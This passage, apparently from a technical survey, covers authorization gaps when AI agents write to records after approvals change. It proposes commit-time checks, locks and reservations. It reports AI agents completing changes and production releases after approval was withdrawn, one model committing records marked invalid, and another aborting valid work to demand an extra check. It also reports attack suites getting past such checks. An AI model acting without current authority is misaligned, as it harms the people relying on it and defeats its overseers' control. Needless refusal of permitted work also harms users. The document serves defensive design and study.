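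Lilienthal and Hong also tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector, which classified pairs of tools by their descriptions, identified 14% of the vulnerable plans. The third defence fused two calls into one so that the model didn't run between them. With all three in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

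The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It probably counts only the runs that the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, the comparison left out most of the vulnerable runs. The shorter gap is the more reliable result, though 0.08 seconds remain.

### A second look just before the write

When a program can't combine the check and the use, MITRE suggests keeping the time between them short, but adds that this "will not fix the problem". Work on browser agents shows how much a late check helps and what it fails to prevent.

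In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that change while the model is thinking. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed when prices or stock levels changed. Agents that identify a button by its place in the page's code handled pop-ups better than agents that click on screen coordinates, but this didn't help when clicking the right button would now have a different effect.

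Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies on one of the agents. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The other was a monitor that recorded changes to the page while the model was processing and cancelled the click if there had been any. It prevented every failure in 14 test cases, each run ten times.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the monitor's last check and the click. In two series of 1,000 trials, simulated attackers who knew roughly how long the agent took to think hit that interval twice in one series and three times in the other. Even at the lower rate, 0.2%, someone who timed an edit against each of the accounts-payable agent's 50 weekly requests would succeed about five times a year.

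An approval can be withdrawn between the last check and the write. Santos-Grueiro tested a workflow in which one service kept approvals and another kept the records. The workflow read both services again just before the write, which stopped changes whose approval was already gone. But when the approver withdrew after the second reading, the change went through in all 15 runs. A third reading would only have moved the gap, because the facts can always change between a separate check and the write.

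### Making the check part of the write

To close the gap, the finance system has to check and write in one indivisible step. If it keeps approvals and supplier records in the same database, it can do this with an ordinary transaction:

```
begin transaction
  lock approval 3 and the record of S-204
  check that approval 3 is in force and unused
  check that approval 3 covers exactly this change
  check that the record is at version 7
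  write the new account and set the version to 8
  mark approval 3 as used
commit
```

If any check fails, the database writes nothing. The locks prevent anyone from withdrawing the approval or editing the record until the transaction ends. The check therefore catches any withdrawal made before the lock, while a later one comes too late to stop the write. MITRE stresses that a program must take the lock before the check, because otherwise the record could change between the two.

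The locks also have to cover facts outside the record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Each request passes the check because it would bring the total to 10, but if both go through, the team has spent 11. Locking the two accounts doesn't help, because the transfers conflict only through the shared budget.

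Peng and Wu ran 256 such transfers against a budget with room for 50. When the policy check and the transfer were separate steps, about 80 transfers went through on average. When the system held a lock on the budget from the check through the transfer, exactly 50 did.

### Five kinds of evidence

Locks settle when to check, but the company still has to decide what to check. Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, lets a service make a change only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact change at the moment of commit. A justification contains up to five kinds of evidence:

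| Evidence | What it has to establish | For the change to S-204's account | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone with the right to approve this exact change has done so, and the approval is still in force | The finance manager's approval | The approval service |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The record is still at version 7 | The finance system |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to come first are complete | Someone has called the contact on file | The system that logs the calls |
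| Binding | The request is the change that the manager approved | The digests match | The finance system |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task | The software that runs the agent's tasks |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The company decides which types of change also need the other three. Each of the 17 product flaws described earlier got past a grant, a premise or a binding.

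The agent can carry a reference to a justification, but it can't supply the evidence. Trusted software collects each piece of evidence from the service responsible for it, and that service signs it.

Let J = (g, P, O, b, e) be a justification made up of a grant, premises, dependencies (O, for obligations), a binding and an eligibility condition, and let c be the exact change requested. With ∧ meaning "and", the justification is valid if

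Valid(J, c) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The Shape test checks that every item the policy requires is present exactly once. The Trusted test checks that each item has a valid signature from a service authorized to attest to that kind of fact. The Coherent test checks that every item names the same justification. The remaining five tests go through the table row by row, using the facts at the moment of the write. If any test fails, the justification is invalid.

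A request may come with several justifications, for example because two managers have approved the same change. If C is the set of them, the service may make the change if

∃ J ∈ C such that Valid(J, c)

or in words, if at least one of them passes every test by itself.

Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate that applies this rule in front of a protected service. It works as follows:

1. CommitGate takes the first justification and confirms that no required item is missing.
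2. It verifies the signatures and confirms that all the items name this justification.
3. It looks up the current facts, such as the approval's status and the record's version.
4. It compares the request with the change that the manager approved.
5. If the justification fails, CommitGate tries the next one. If it passes, CommitGate forwards the request to the protected service.
6. The protected service checks the authority again, this time as part of the write.

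If no justification passes, CommitGate reports whether the evidence was missing or was complete but either out of date or for a different change. An agent can use this to decide whether to fetch a missing document or ask for a new approval.

Step 6 protects against races, since the facts can still change after step 5. A company could leave CommitGate out and put all the checks inside the finance system, and Santos-Grueiro found that services built this way were equally safe. The advantage of a separate program is that it can be reused. The same 227 lines of checking code worked unchanged with several kinds of service, including a ticket system, a code repository and a database.

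### A withdrawn approval and an unchanged record

Suppose the finance manager approves S-204's new account at 14:02. At 14:06 the supplier's real contact rings back and says the company has never changed banks, so the manager withdraws the approval. At 14:07 the agent, which has not been notified, sends its request.

| Test at 14:07 | Result |
|---|---|
| The request matches the approved digest | Pass |
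| The approval hasn't expired | Pass |
| The record is still at version 7 | Pass |
| The approval is still in force | Fail |

A finance system that runs only the first three tests sends the next payment to the fraudster. Checking the version number doesn't catch the problem, because the manager changed the approval and the supplier record stayed the same.

Many systems have only the version check. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) describes conditional requests, in which a program tells a web server to apply a change only if a stated condition holds, such as the record still being at a certain version. These prevent a "lost update", where one person's edit silently overwrites another's. The check is atomic with the write, so the record can't change between the two, but it covers only the record, not the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's workflow with separate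 services, a conditional request let the change through in all 15 runs in which the approver had withdrawn approval.

The company could raise the record's version number whenever someone withdraws an approval, so that the version check would fail. But this would also cancel every other pending approval for S-204, including those unrelated to the bank account.

### Two approvals that don't add up to one

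A finance system can run all five kinds of test and still go wrong if it runs them separately, as in the earlier case of the two managers. Here, approval 3 is the first manager's, given at version 7, and approval 4 is the second manager's, given at version 8 and since withdrawn.

| Test | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an approval for this change in force? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
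| Does an approval name the current version, 8? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Result | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

Every item in the last column is authentic and up to date, so better signatures or fresher data wouldn't help. The formula's Coherent test prevents the error because the grant from approval 3 and the premise from approval 4 name different justifications, so no single J contains both. When Santos-Grueiro removed only this test from the LangChain version of CommitGate, the change went through.

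If the second manager hadn't withdrawn, approval 4's evidence would pass and the change could go ahead, even if approval 3 was outdated. This is sensible when either manager may approve alone, but it means that one manager's withdrawal doesn't stop a change that another has validly approved. A company that wants any objection to block the change has to add "nobody has objected" to the premises.

The Coherent test relies on accurate records of which version each manager saw. If the software paired approval 3 with version 8 because the agent reported that number, the evidence would refer to a single justification and pass the test, even if the manager had seen a different version. The software should therefore take the version from the approval itself.

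Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, estimates how much each part of the final check contributes. Shu took 10,302 of an agent's proposed actions and simulated changes between the first check and the write, which made 4,403 of the actions invalid. A final check of only the action let through 60.5% of the invalid ones, and a final check of only the authority behind it let through 39.0%. Checking both stopped all the invalid actions and refused none of the 5,899 valid ones. The exact percentages depend on the mix of changes that Shu simulated.

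### What agents do when an approval disappears

A careful agent might notice by itself that its approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on simulated business services. The prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through a run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

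Each model did 36 such runs in each of three settings. It received no signal in the first, a factual notice of the change in the second, and a tool for looking up the current status in the third. The services in these runs did not check the approval themselves. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
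|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of the agent's ordinary tools could have shown the change. Even a perfectly obedient agent would have gone ahead in those runs. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, since the agent could have discovered the change by reading the record again. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 8 of those, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13.

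The notices worked well when they arrived in time. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it. The status tool substantially helped only GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models often didn't use it. If a company relies on its agent to look things up, its protection therefore depends heavily on which model it uses.

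The figures for Fable 5 aren't directly comparable with the rest because the runs it answered cover a different mix of tasks. Anthropic's interface refused 107 of the model's 288 runs under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others. Refusals were about as common in runs where nothing changed (26 of 72) as in the others (81 of 216), so the change itself doesn't seem to have caused them.

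Telling a model that its evidence is out of date doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In a simpler study, Santos-Grueiro showed the models a record with a validation result and asked them to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 records marked as invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4, but it aborted all 54 records with nothing wrong. Its stated reason for those aborts was the need for another check, which the study didn't allow. Sonnet committed none of the invalid records and 22 of the 54 good ones.

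Some software, such as LangChain, shows the agent a record's state when the agent requests a write, waits for a person to approve, and then runs the stored request. If the record changes during the wait, the model has no turn in which to notice. In 23 such runs, LangChain applied all 28 waiting writes without current authority. When Santos-Grueiro repeated the cases with a check in the ticket service and another in front of the tool, all 28 writes failed.

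After a refusal, an agent also has to find a legitimate way to continue, such as reading the new version and asking again. Each model had 42 runs with a protected service in which such a way existed. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 runs that its provider answered. A company using Sonnet in such a workflow would lose less time to computing the check than to tasks that stop and wait for a person.

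### Releasing code without approval

A second study used real software and ran longer. Agents built on OpenHands, an open-source coding system, fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested and published their fixes. The release service required separate approvals for publishing to production and to staging. After the agent had read the production approval, the service's owner silently withdrew it.

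GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each did four runs with a release service that checked only whether the repository was in the expected state. All 12 releases went to production without approval. In another 12 runs, the service also checked the approval as part of publishing, and no release went to production. When the approval was intact, the same check let all 12 releases through.

Since all the agents tried to publish, the counts of 12 and zero follow from how the services worked. The agents' behavior is more informative. Their instructions named a command for looking up the approval's status, but none used it before first trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 runs, which their instructions allowed, and stopped in the remaining run. The Qwen and Gemma results are weak evidence either way, because those models published in only 2 of 32 runs and mostly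 ran into errors or the step limit.

Every unapproved release passed the tests for its bug fix, so checking only whether the code worked would not have revealed the problem. Santos-Grueiro found that the scoring in τ-bench, the collection of customer-service conversations, also missed unapproved changes. He added an approval to three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) that could disappear just before the agent's first change. When it did, each of the four larger models still made the change in all three tasks, and τ-bench's official scorer gave full credit every time.

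The scorer compares only the final state of the database with the expected one, so it also gave zero to models that learned of the withdrawal and correctly left the record alone. τ-bench was not designed to test withdrawn approvals, so this is not a flaw in the benchmark itself. But a developer who uses such scores to train or choose agents rewards them for finishing the task whether or not they have permission. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation alongside task success.

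### When approvals and records live in different services

The transaction shown earlier works only if the approval and the supplier record are in the same database. Many companies keep approvals in a separate workflow system, and the finance system can't lock a row in that system's database. If it queries the workflow system to check that the approval is still in force, the result may be out of date by the time it arrives.

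Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use credential. The approval service issues it just before the write, after confirming that the approval is in force. The reservation specifies the approval, the policy version, the exact change, the record version, an expiry time and a random number. The finance system checks the reservation, makes the change and records the random number as used, all in one transaction.

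The price is a short period in which a withdrawal has no effect. If the manager withdraws after the service has issued the reservation, the finance system doesn't know and may still make the change until the reservation expires. Let τ be the reservation's lifetime and ε the most by which either service's clock can differ from the true time. The latest possible write comes

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the reservation. One ε covers an approval service whose clock runs fast, so that it sets the expiry too late, and the other covers a finance system whose clock runs slow. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the manager's withdrawal takes effect after at most 1.002 seconds.

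A shorter lifetime narrows this window but makes the reservation more likely to expire before the finance system can use it. Santos-Grueiro had 16 programs write to different records at the same time on cloud machines. With a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, about 96% of the writes finished in time. At 300 milliseconds, at least 99.9% did on average, and at one second all of them did. For S-204, a second of exposure is short compared with the minutes or hours in which the manager could already have withdrawn her approval. The service issues the reservation at the last moment because one issued when she approved would have to last as long as the agent might take to act.

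*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) avoids this window by checking for withdrawals at the final write, even after the system has issued a permit. The component that makes the write therefore needs the current list of withdrawals, which brings back the problem of keeping the two services synchronized. Santos-Grueiro ran the *CONTINUITY* software unmodified and found that it refused a permit whose approval was no longer in force, but accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had moved to version 8. An application that needs the version check has to add it. If the company can move its approvals into the finance system's database, it needs neither design, and a withdrawal takes effect at once.

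Reservations can also begin earlier, while the reviewer is still deciding. Peng and Wu tested a transfer that was waiting for approval while another request competed for the same budget. Without a reservation, the competing request used up the money, and the final check correctly refused the transfer even though it had just been approved. When the system reserved the money from the start, it rejected the competing request and the approved transfer went through. The drawback is that the reserved money is unavailable to other requests until the reviewer decides.

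Some actions don't fit inside a database transaction. If the finance system asks a bank to send money and the connection drops, it can't determine whether the bank sent it. Trying again could pay the invoice twice, and giving up could leave it unpaid. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original reservation open and allows one new attempt only after establishing that the first had no effect and can no longer have one. In a test, the prototype blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests, though it ran on a single machine under failures specified in advance.

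### How long the check takes

Santos-Grueiro timed the whole sequence of checking the evidence, issuing a reservation and using it for a write. The median time was 47 to 57 milliseconds, depending on whether the services ran on a desktop or on cloud machines. Splitting the two services between cloud machines accounted for 2.4 to 3.0 of those milliseconds.

Most of this time is unrelated to the formula. A simpler program that received the same evidence and used the same reservations was less than a millisecond faster on average, and CommitGate's decision whether to admit the request added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds. Neither comparison includes a write with no check, so the full time the mechanism adds is somewhere between these figures and the total. Shu's measurements suggest that saving the result safely is the slow part. Issuing and verifying an authorisation took 0.087 milliseconds,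 but a version that also stored which authorisations it had used took about 21 milliseconds.

A twentieth of a second is negligible for a change that a person has spent several minutes reviewing. It could matter for an agent that makes thousands of small changes an hour, but few of those changes should need individual approval.

### What the proofs assume

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified 139 theorems about a model of commit-time authorization. The main ones establish that CommitGate never mixes evidence from different justifications, that every change in any sequence of events had a valid justification when the service made it, and that a reservation works once and only for its exact change. They hold under these conditions:

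- The policy names every fact that matters.
- Every protected change goes through the service that checks it.
- The final check and the write form one indivisible step.
- The services that vouch for facts are honest, never reuse an identifier, and pair each approval with the version at which someone gave it.
- For reservations, the clocks stay within the stated error.

The proofs also assume that a record never returns to an earlier version number. That rules out using a digest of the record's contents as the version, but a counter that only goes up is safe.

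Lean checked the model, not the Python programs in the experiments, and the model leaves out crashes and changes of policy. The two prototypes with separate services don't fully meet the fourth condition. In one, the evidence names the version that the agent observed, and in the other, the approval itself, rather than a separate premise, names the version. The guarantee that an accepted change has a live approval for the current version therefore doesn't automatically apply to them. Neither prototype let through an unauthorised change in testing, but only the tests support that result.

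The first condition is the hardest to meet, and no proof can help with it. Shu ran a suite of 2,560 attacks that Zheng and Yang had written to test their own system. Shu's check, which had stopped every invalid action in the earlier simulation, let through 25% of the attacks because they involved facts it didn't cover, such as where a piece of data came from. A reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's design let through 44.5%, and Zheng and Yang's system let through none. The ranking means little, because a system has an advantage on a suite its own designers wrote, and Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different final service. The drop in Shu's results is informative, though, because the mechanism was the same in both tests. If the company's policy doesn't list the call to S-204's contact as a dependency, a finance system that applies the policy flawlessly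 will enter the new account without that call.

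## Which changes to a record should cancel an approval

Suppose the finance system refuses to write S-204's new bank account because the record has moved from version 7 to version 8. The only difference is a new phone number for the supplier's warehouse. The check worked correctly, but it cancelled an approval that was still good. The company can avoid this by choosing more carefully which changes cancel an approval.

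### Three rules

The strictest rule cancels an approval after any change in the system. Under this rule, the finance system keeps one counter that goes up with every edit, and an approval is valid only until the next edit. The second rule cancels an approval after any change to the record, which is how the version check has worked so far. The third cancels it only when a fact the decision depended on has changed, so somebody has to list those facts in advance.

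| Change after the approval | Any change in the system | Any change to the record | Only a listed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier moves office | Cancel | Keep | Keep |
| S-204's warehouse gets a new phone number | Cancel | Cancel | Keep |
| Someone puts a fraud flag on S-204's record | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel, if the list includes fraud flags |
| Someone flags S-204 in a separate fraud database | Cancel, if the counter covers that database | Keep | Cancel, if the list includes that database |

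The last row shows that a stricter rule isn't always safer. The version of S-204's record doesn't change when someone edits another database, so the second rule misses the flag.

A change to the contact's phone number should cancel the approval, because the reviewer relied on a call to the contact on file. If a colleague corrects that number because the old one was wrong, the person who confirmed the new account may have been the fraudster. A change to the warehouse's phone number doesn't need to cancel the approval.

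### The three rules in a database

Zheng and colleagues compared these rules on 16 operations, such as restarting a job, granting a role and releasing a data snapshot for use. They paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one pair, an agent reads version 17 of a snapshot, which has passed validation. Before it releases the snapshot, either the validation result changes to "failed" or someone updates an audit field. Either change moves the snapshot to version 18, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe.

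The operations ran on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, while a second program made its change at the worst moment, between the check and the write if there was a gap. Each rule was tested in 3,520 attempts: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with none.

| Rule | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
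| Any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Any change to the record | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Only a listed fact | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% comes from the test's design, in which four out of five harmless changes touched the record. The safe completion rates also include attempts where the agent's write failed but the other program had left the record in a valid final state. These attempts seem to account for about 20 points of each rule's rate, so the rules differ more in the work the agent itself completed than in the last column.

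The stricter rules block more attempts unnecessarily when more of the edits are harmless. In a second test, 16 programs kept editing records while agents took 0.3 seconds to decide. When 10% of the edits were harmless, the record rule blocked 4.8% of attempts unnecessarily. When 70% were harmless, it blocked 45.5% unnecessarily, and agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts under the third rule, 33.5% under the second and 3.5% under the first.

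The third rule's clean result holds only for the conditions that Zheng and colleagues listed. They also tried five hazards outside the list, and the rule failed to stop any of them in any trial. The five were granting a role after its approval had expired, deleting a file that something had just begun to use, releasing a snapshot after a newer one was already out, replacing a credential that was already being replaced, and adding workers to a job after the quota had run out.

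The two stricter rules stopped the three hazards that changed the record itself. All three rules missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, because those facts were in other tables. Even the system-wide counter didn't count changes to those tables.

Adding the missing condition to the list solves only part of the problem. When Zheng and colleagues had the program check for new uses of the file before deleting it, the check caught uses already recorded, but in all 100 trials it missed one that was being recorded at the same moment. The deletion became safe only when the program deleting the file and the program recording the use both had to take the same lock first.

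### Changed facts and failed conditions

The third rule could mean that an approval lapses whenever a listed fact changes, or only when the change makes a required condition false.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes the second reading. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can go ahead. If it falls to £50, or another worker pays the refund first, the software blocks the agent's refund. If someone corrects the order to show that the item wasn't defective, the agent has to plan again. If the customer's display name changes, the software updates the name and continues.

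Their prototype gave the intended response in all 210,000 runs, while a strict version rule made the agent replan after each of the 84,000 safe changes. The runs repeat only 15 cases, and the prototype applied the same rules that defined the right answers, so the result shows that the software works but doesn't show that anyone can write complete rules. When the researchers randomly deleted the link between a decisive fact and the pending action in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe trials, the prototype wrongly allowed about the same share of those trials (0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97%).

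*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) takes the first reading. A claims agent may approve payouts below $5,000 by itself and approves one of $4,800. If a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, the approval lapses and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. A rise to $4,900 would also cancel the approval, although a fresh check would permit the payment. Changing the estimate back to $4,800 wouldn't restore the approval, because the log would still show the change.

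Which changes should cancel an approval depends on who made the decision. If code approved the refund because £80 is less than £100, only the comparison matters, and code can repeat it. A finance manager weighs facts in ways that nobody has written down, so a change to any fact she relied on should cancel her approval. Her approval should also be cancelled if someone sets a fraud flag and then clears it before the write. Every condition is true again, but she would probably want to know why someone raised the flag.

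### The software should remember the version

Under the record rule, the finance system compares the record's current version number with the number of the version the agent read. It could take the earlier number from its own log or from the agent's request, but the number in the request may be wrong because models sometimes copy numbers incorrectly.

Suppose the agent reads version 7 but writes "version 8" in its request. A colleague then adds a fraud flag, which moves the record to version 8. The numbers match, so the write goes through.

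Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the check used the version number the model had written, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. When it used the number the software had recorded at the time of the read, none did. Most of the errors came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and caused unsafe writes in 14.7% of its decisions. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number more accurately and stayed at or below 1.1%. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the software already has the correct number, so there is no reason to rely on the model for it.

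### Writes that cancel each other

The record rule can also block most changes when many agents work on one record. Santos-Grueiro had 16 workers try to change the same record at once, each with permission for its current version. Only one in 16 attempts (6.25%) completed. With four workers, 25% completed. The first write moved the record to a new version, which invalidated the other permissions. Making the permissions last longer didn't help, because they still applied only to the old version.

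An agent can cancel its own approval by changing the record. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two changes to a ticket together, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma reread the ticket and obtained a new approval. Fable resent the change and also obtained one. Sonnet stopped after reading the ticket, and Qwen again sent its calls together and never completed the second change.

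The same thing would happen if S-204's reviewer separately approved a new bank account and a new address for payment notices. The agent should put both changes in one proposal, so that she approves them together and the finance system writes them in one step. Combining the changes doesn't help when two people propose different bank accounts for S-204, but in that case the refusal is useful, because whoever approved the second account believed it would replace the old one, not an account that a colleague had just entered.

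### Choosing a rule for supplier records

The company can estimate what the record rule would cost. If unrelated edits reach a record at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and an approval waits t hours, the chance that at least one edit cancels it is

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose each supplier record gets one unrelated edit every 160 working hours, or about once a month, and an approval waits four hours. The chance of an unnecessary cancellation is then about 2.5%. At 50 requests a week, the reviewer would have about one extra decision a week. The real figure may be higher, since a supplier that changes banks may be changing other details too. The system-wide rule would cancel almost every approval, because 2,000 suppliers would generate about 50 edits in those four hours.

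For supplier records, a complete list of the relevant facts would save the reviewer only about one decision a week, while omitting a fact could let a fraud through. The company could instead start with the record rule and exempt a few fields that clearly don't matter, such as the warehouse's phone number. Forgetting to exempt a field would then cause an unnecessary review, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The company would still have to list relevant facts outside the record, such as those in the fraud database.

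A record that changes every few minutes, such as a shared budget, needs the third rule. When nobody is sure which inputs affected the decision, Lyu and colleagues suggest a cautious version that treats the decision as depending on everything the agent was given.

### Approvals that go out of date without an edit

Some approvals become wrong just because conditions change. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied this using five simulators of self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own settings as they run. The simulated systems included a network of wireless devices, an online marketplace that repairs itself and a service that assigns jobs to servers. They used a fixed rule to judge whether each proposed action was acceptable, for example whether the network was losing at most 10% of its data packets. They then applied the rule to the same action eight simulation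 steps later.

The share of actions whose verdict had changed, whether from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse, ranged from 5.3% in job assignment to 48.4% in the wireless network. Among actions that were acceptable when approved, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become unacceptable.

A short expiry time doesn't always help. In the wireless network, verdicts changed almost as often after one step as after eight. In the marketplace, the rate rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so acting faster would have avoided many of the changes.

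Shraga and colleagues instead give each approval its own lifetime, up to a fixed maximum:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

If packet loss is 6%, the limit is 10% and the figure has been moving by about one point per step, the approval lasts four steps, the time packet loss would take to reach the limit at that rate. Setting the expiry this way cut the share of approvals that went bad to between 0% and 1.8%. The effect on performance was measured only in the wireless network, where performance was as good as with no expiry, while a fixed deadline made it clearly worse. The estimate can be wrong if conditions change suddenly. The approvals in this test also came from a fixed rule, not from a language model or a person, so the results show the effect of time but not of mistakes in the original decision.

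A company could use the same calculation for a payment approved when an account held €20,000 more than it needed. If the balance usually moves by €5,000 a day, the approval would last about four days. But if the finance system can read the balance at the moment of payment, it should do that instead. The calculation doesn't help with S-204's new account, because a phone confirmation has no measurable distance from a limit. The company has to choose that expiry date by judgement.

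Shraga and colleagues also want each approval to state what happens if it expires, since doing nothing isn't always safe. If S-204's approval expires, the next payment goes to the old account, which the supplier may have closed. It would be better to hold the payment until someone decides.

### New instructions from the user

The user can also change her mind. Suppose a clerk has asked the agent to update the accounts of S-204 and S-311, and the reviewer has approved both updates. The clerk then says that S-311 has sent a corrected invoice. The approval for S-311 should lapse, but the reviewer doesn't need to be asked about S-204 again.

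Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, built a system that makes this distinction. It keeps a graph of what the user has authorised, what trusted sources report, and what follows from the two. Each entry is linked to the entries it depends on. If Δ is the set of entries that a new instruction or fact changes directly, the system re-examines

Δ ∪ {every entry that depends on Δ, directly or through other entries}

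and leaves the rest alone.

In the paper's example, a user books flights for passengers A and B and then changes B's travel date. The system discards B's chosen flight and keeps everything about A. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks the user only to raise the limit for B. It also skips any question whose answer will follow from the answer to another. The user's consent can't override a business rule, such as a ban on cancelling certain tickets.

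Wang and colleagues tested the method on 936 constructed cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action ran. When the user would answer at most four questions, a system that cancelled everything after a change reached the right outcome in 37.5% of cases, while selective cancellation did so in 91.7%. Neither system ran an unsafe action. With 16 answers, the figures were 79.2% and 100%. A system that ignored the changes ran an unsafe action in 702 cases.

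These cases favour selective cancellation because each contains several separate branches of approvals. On 50 ordinary airline tasks, the share completed safely was 16 percentage points higher with selective cancellation than with cancelling everything for one model, four points higher for another and the same for the third. Each task ran only once, so the benefit in everyday work is uncertain. Across 492 airline and retail tasks, the whole system, including its other checks, reduced the number with an unsafe action from 75 to 8.

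### What should happen after a cancellation

Bhadane and colleagues separate an approval, which records what someone decided, from an allowance, which is the current permission to proceed. A change to the record should cancel the allowance and leave the approval in the log. An auditor can then see that the manager approved the account at version 7, and why the finance system didn't act on the approval.

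The next step depends on what changed:

| What changed | What the finance system should do |
|---|---|
| A field on the exempt list | Go ahead |
| A fact that code can test completely, such as a spending limit | Test it again and go ahead if it passes |
| A fact the reviewer weighed, such as the contact's number | Ask her again |
| The approval itself, because she withdrew it, or a new fraud flag | Stop until a person reopens the request |

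The finance system also has to give the agent the reason for a refusal. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models 1,839 refusals after which any retry would have been unsafe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 26.6% of the time when the message included the current record instead, 5.2% when it reported that a required condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition and its current value. The service would still block an unsafe retry, so the main benefit is less wasted work. A refusal caused by a fraud flag may need a vaguer message, since the agent might repeat the reason in an email to the fraudster.

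*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) allows the software to reuse an earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the evidence is equivalent and the reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement. Evidence is equivalent if it matches exactly after the software removes differences declared irrelevant. A model's opinion that two cases look alike is not enough. Each reuse creates a new record that leads back to the original decision. If any test fails, the software requests a new decision from a person.

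When the reviewer does have to decide again, she should see first what has changed since she last looked:

```
You approved:   account 40128837 for S-204, at version 7
Changed since:  contact's phone number, edited by a purchasing clerk at 14:05
Your decision:  approve the same account at version 8?
```

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses this approach for data-sharing policies. Reviewers see each draft as a list of differences from the published version. The system treats any difference with an unclear effect as a loosening of the policy, and flagged drafts need two approvers. The invoice and the record of the phone call should stay on the same screen as this list, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more context.

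Repeat requests also use up reviewers' attention, and people who see too many prompts start approving them by habit. In 42 scripted workflows, Bhadane and colleagues' system sent 32.6% of proposed actions to a person, compared with 11.6% for a system that never rechecked its decisions. Much of that increase was justified, because the scripts included 15 approvals that later became invalid. In five further cases with many irrelevant events, cancelling on any change caused 74 needless rechecks by the software, while cancelling only on relevant changes caused none.

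The company can send fewer approval requests by combining several edits into one request and waiting a few minutes for a colleague to finish editing. It should also limit repeat requests for the same record. If S-204's approval lapses three times in a day, someone should find out why the record keeps changing before the reviewer sees it again. Otherwise, anyone who can edit a minor field could block a change indefinitely, or keep sending the reviewer the same request until she stops reading it.

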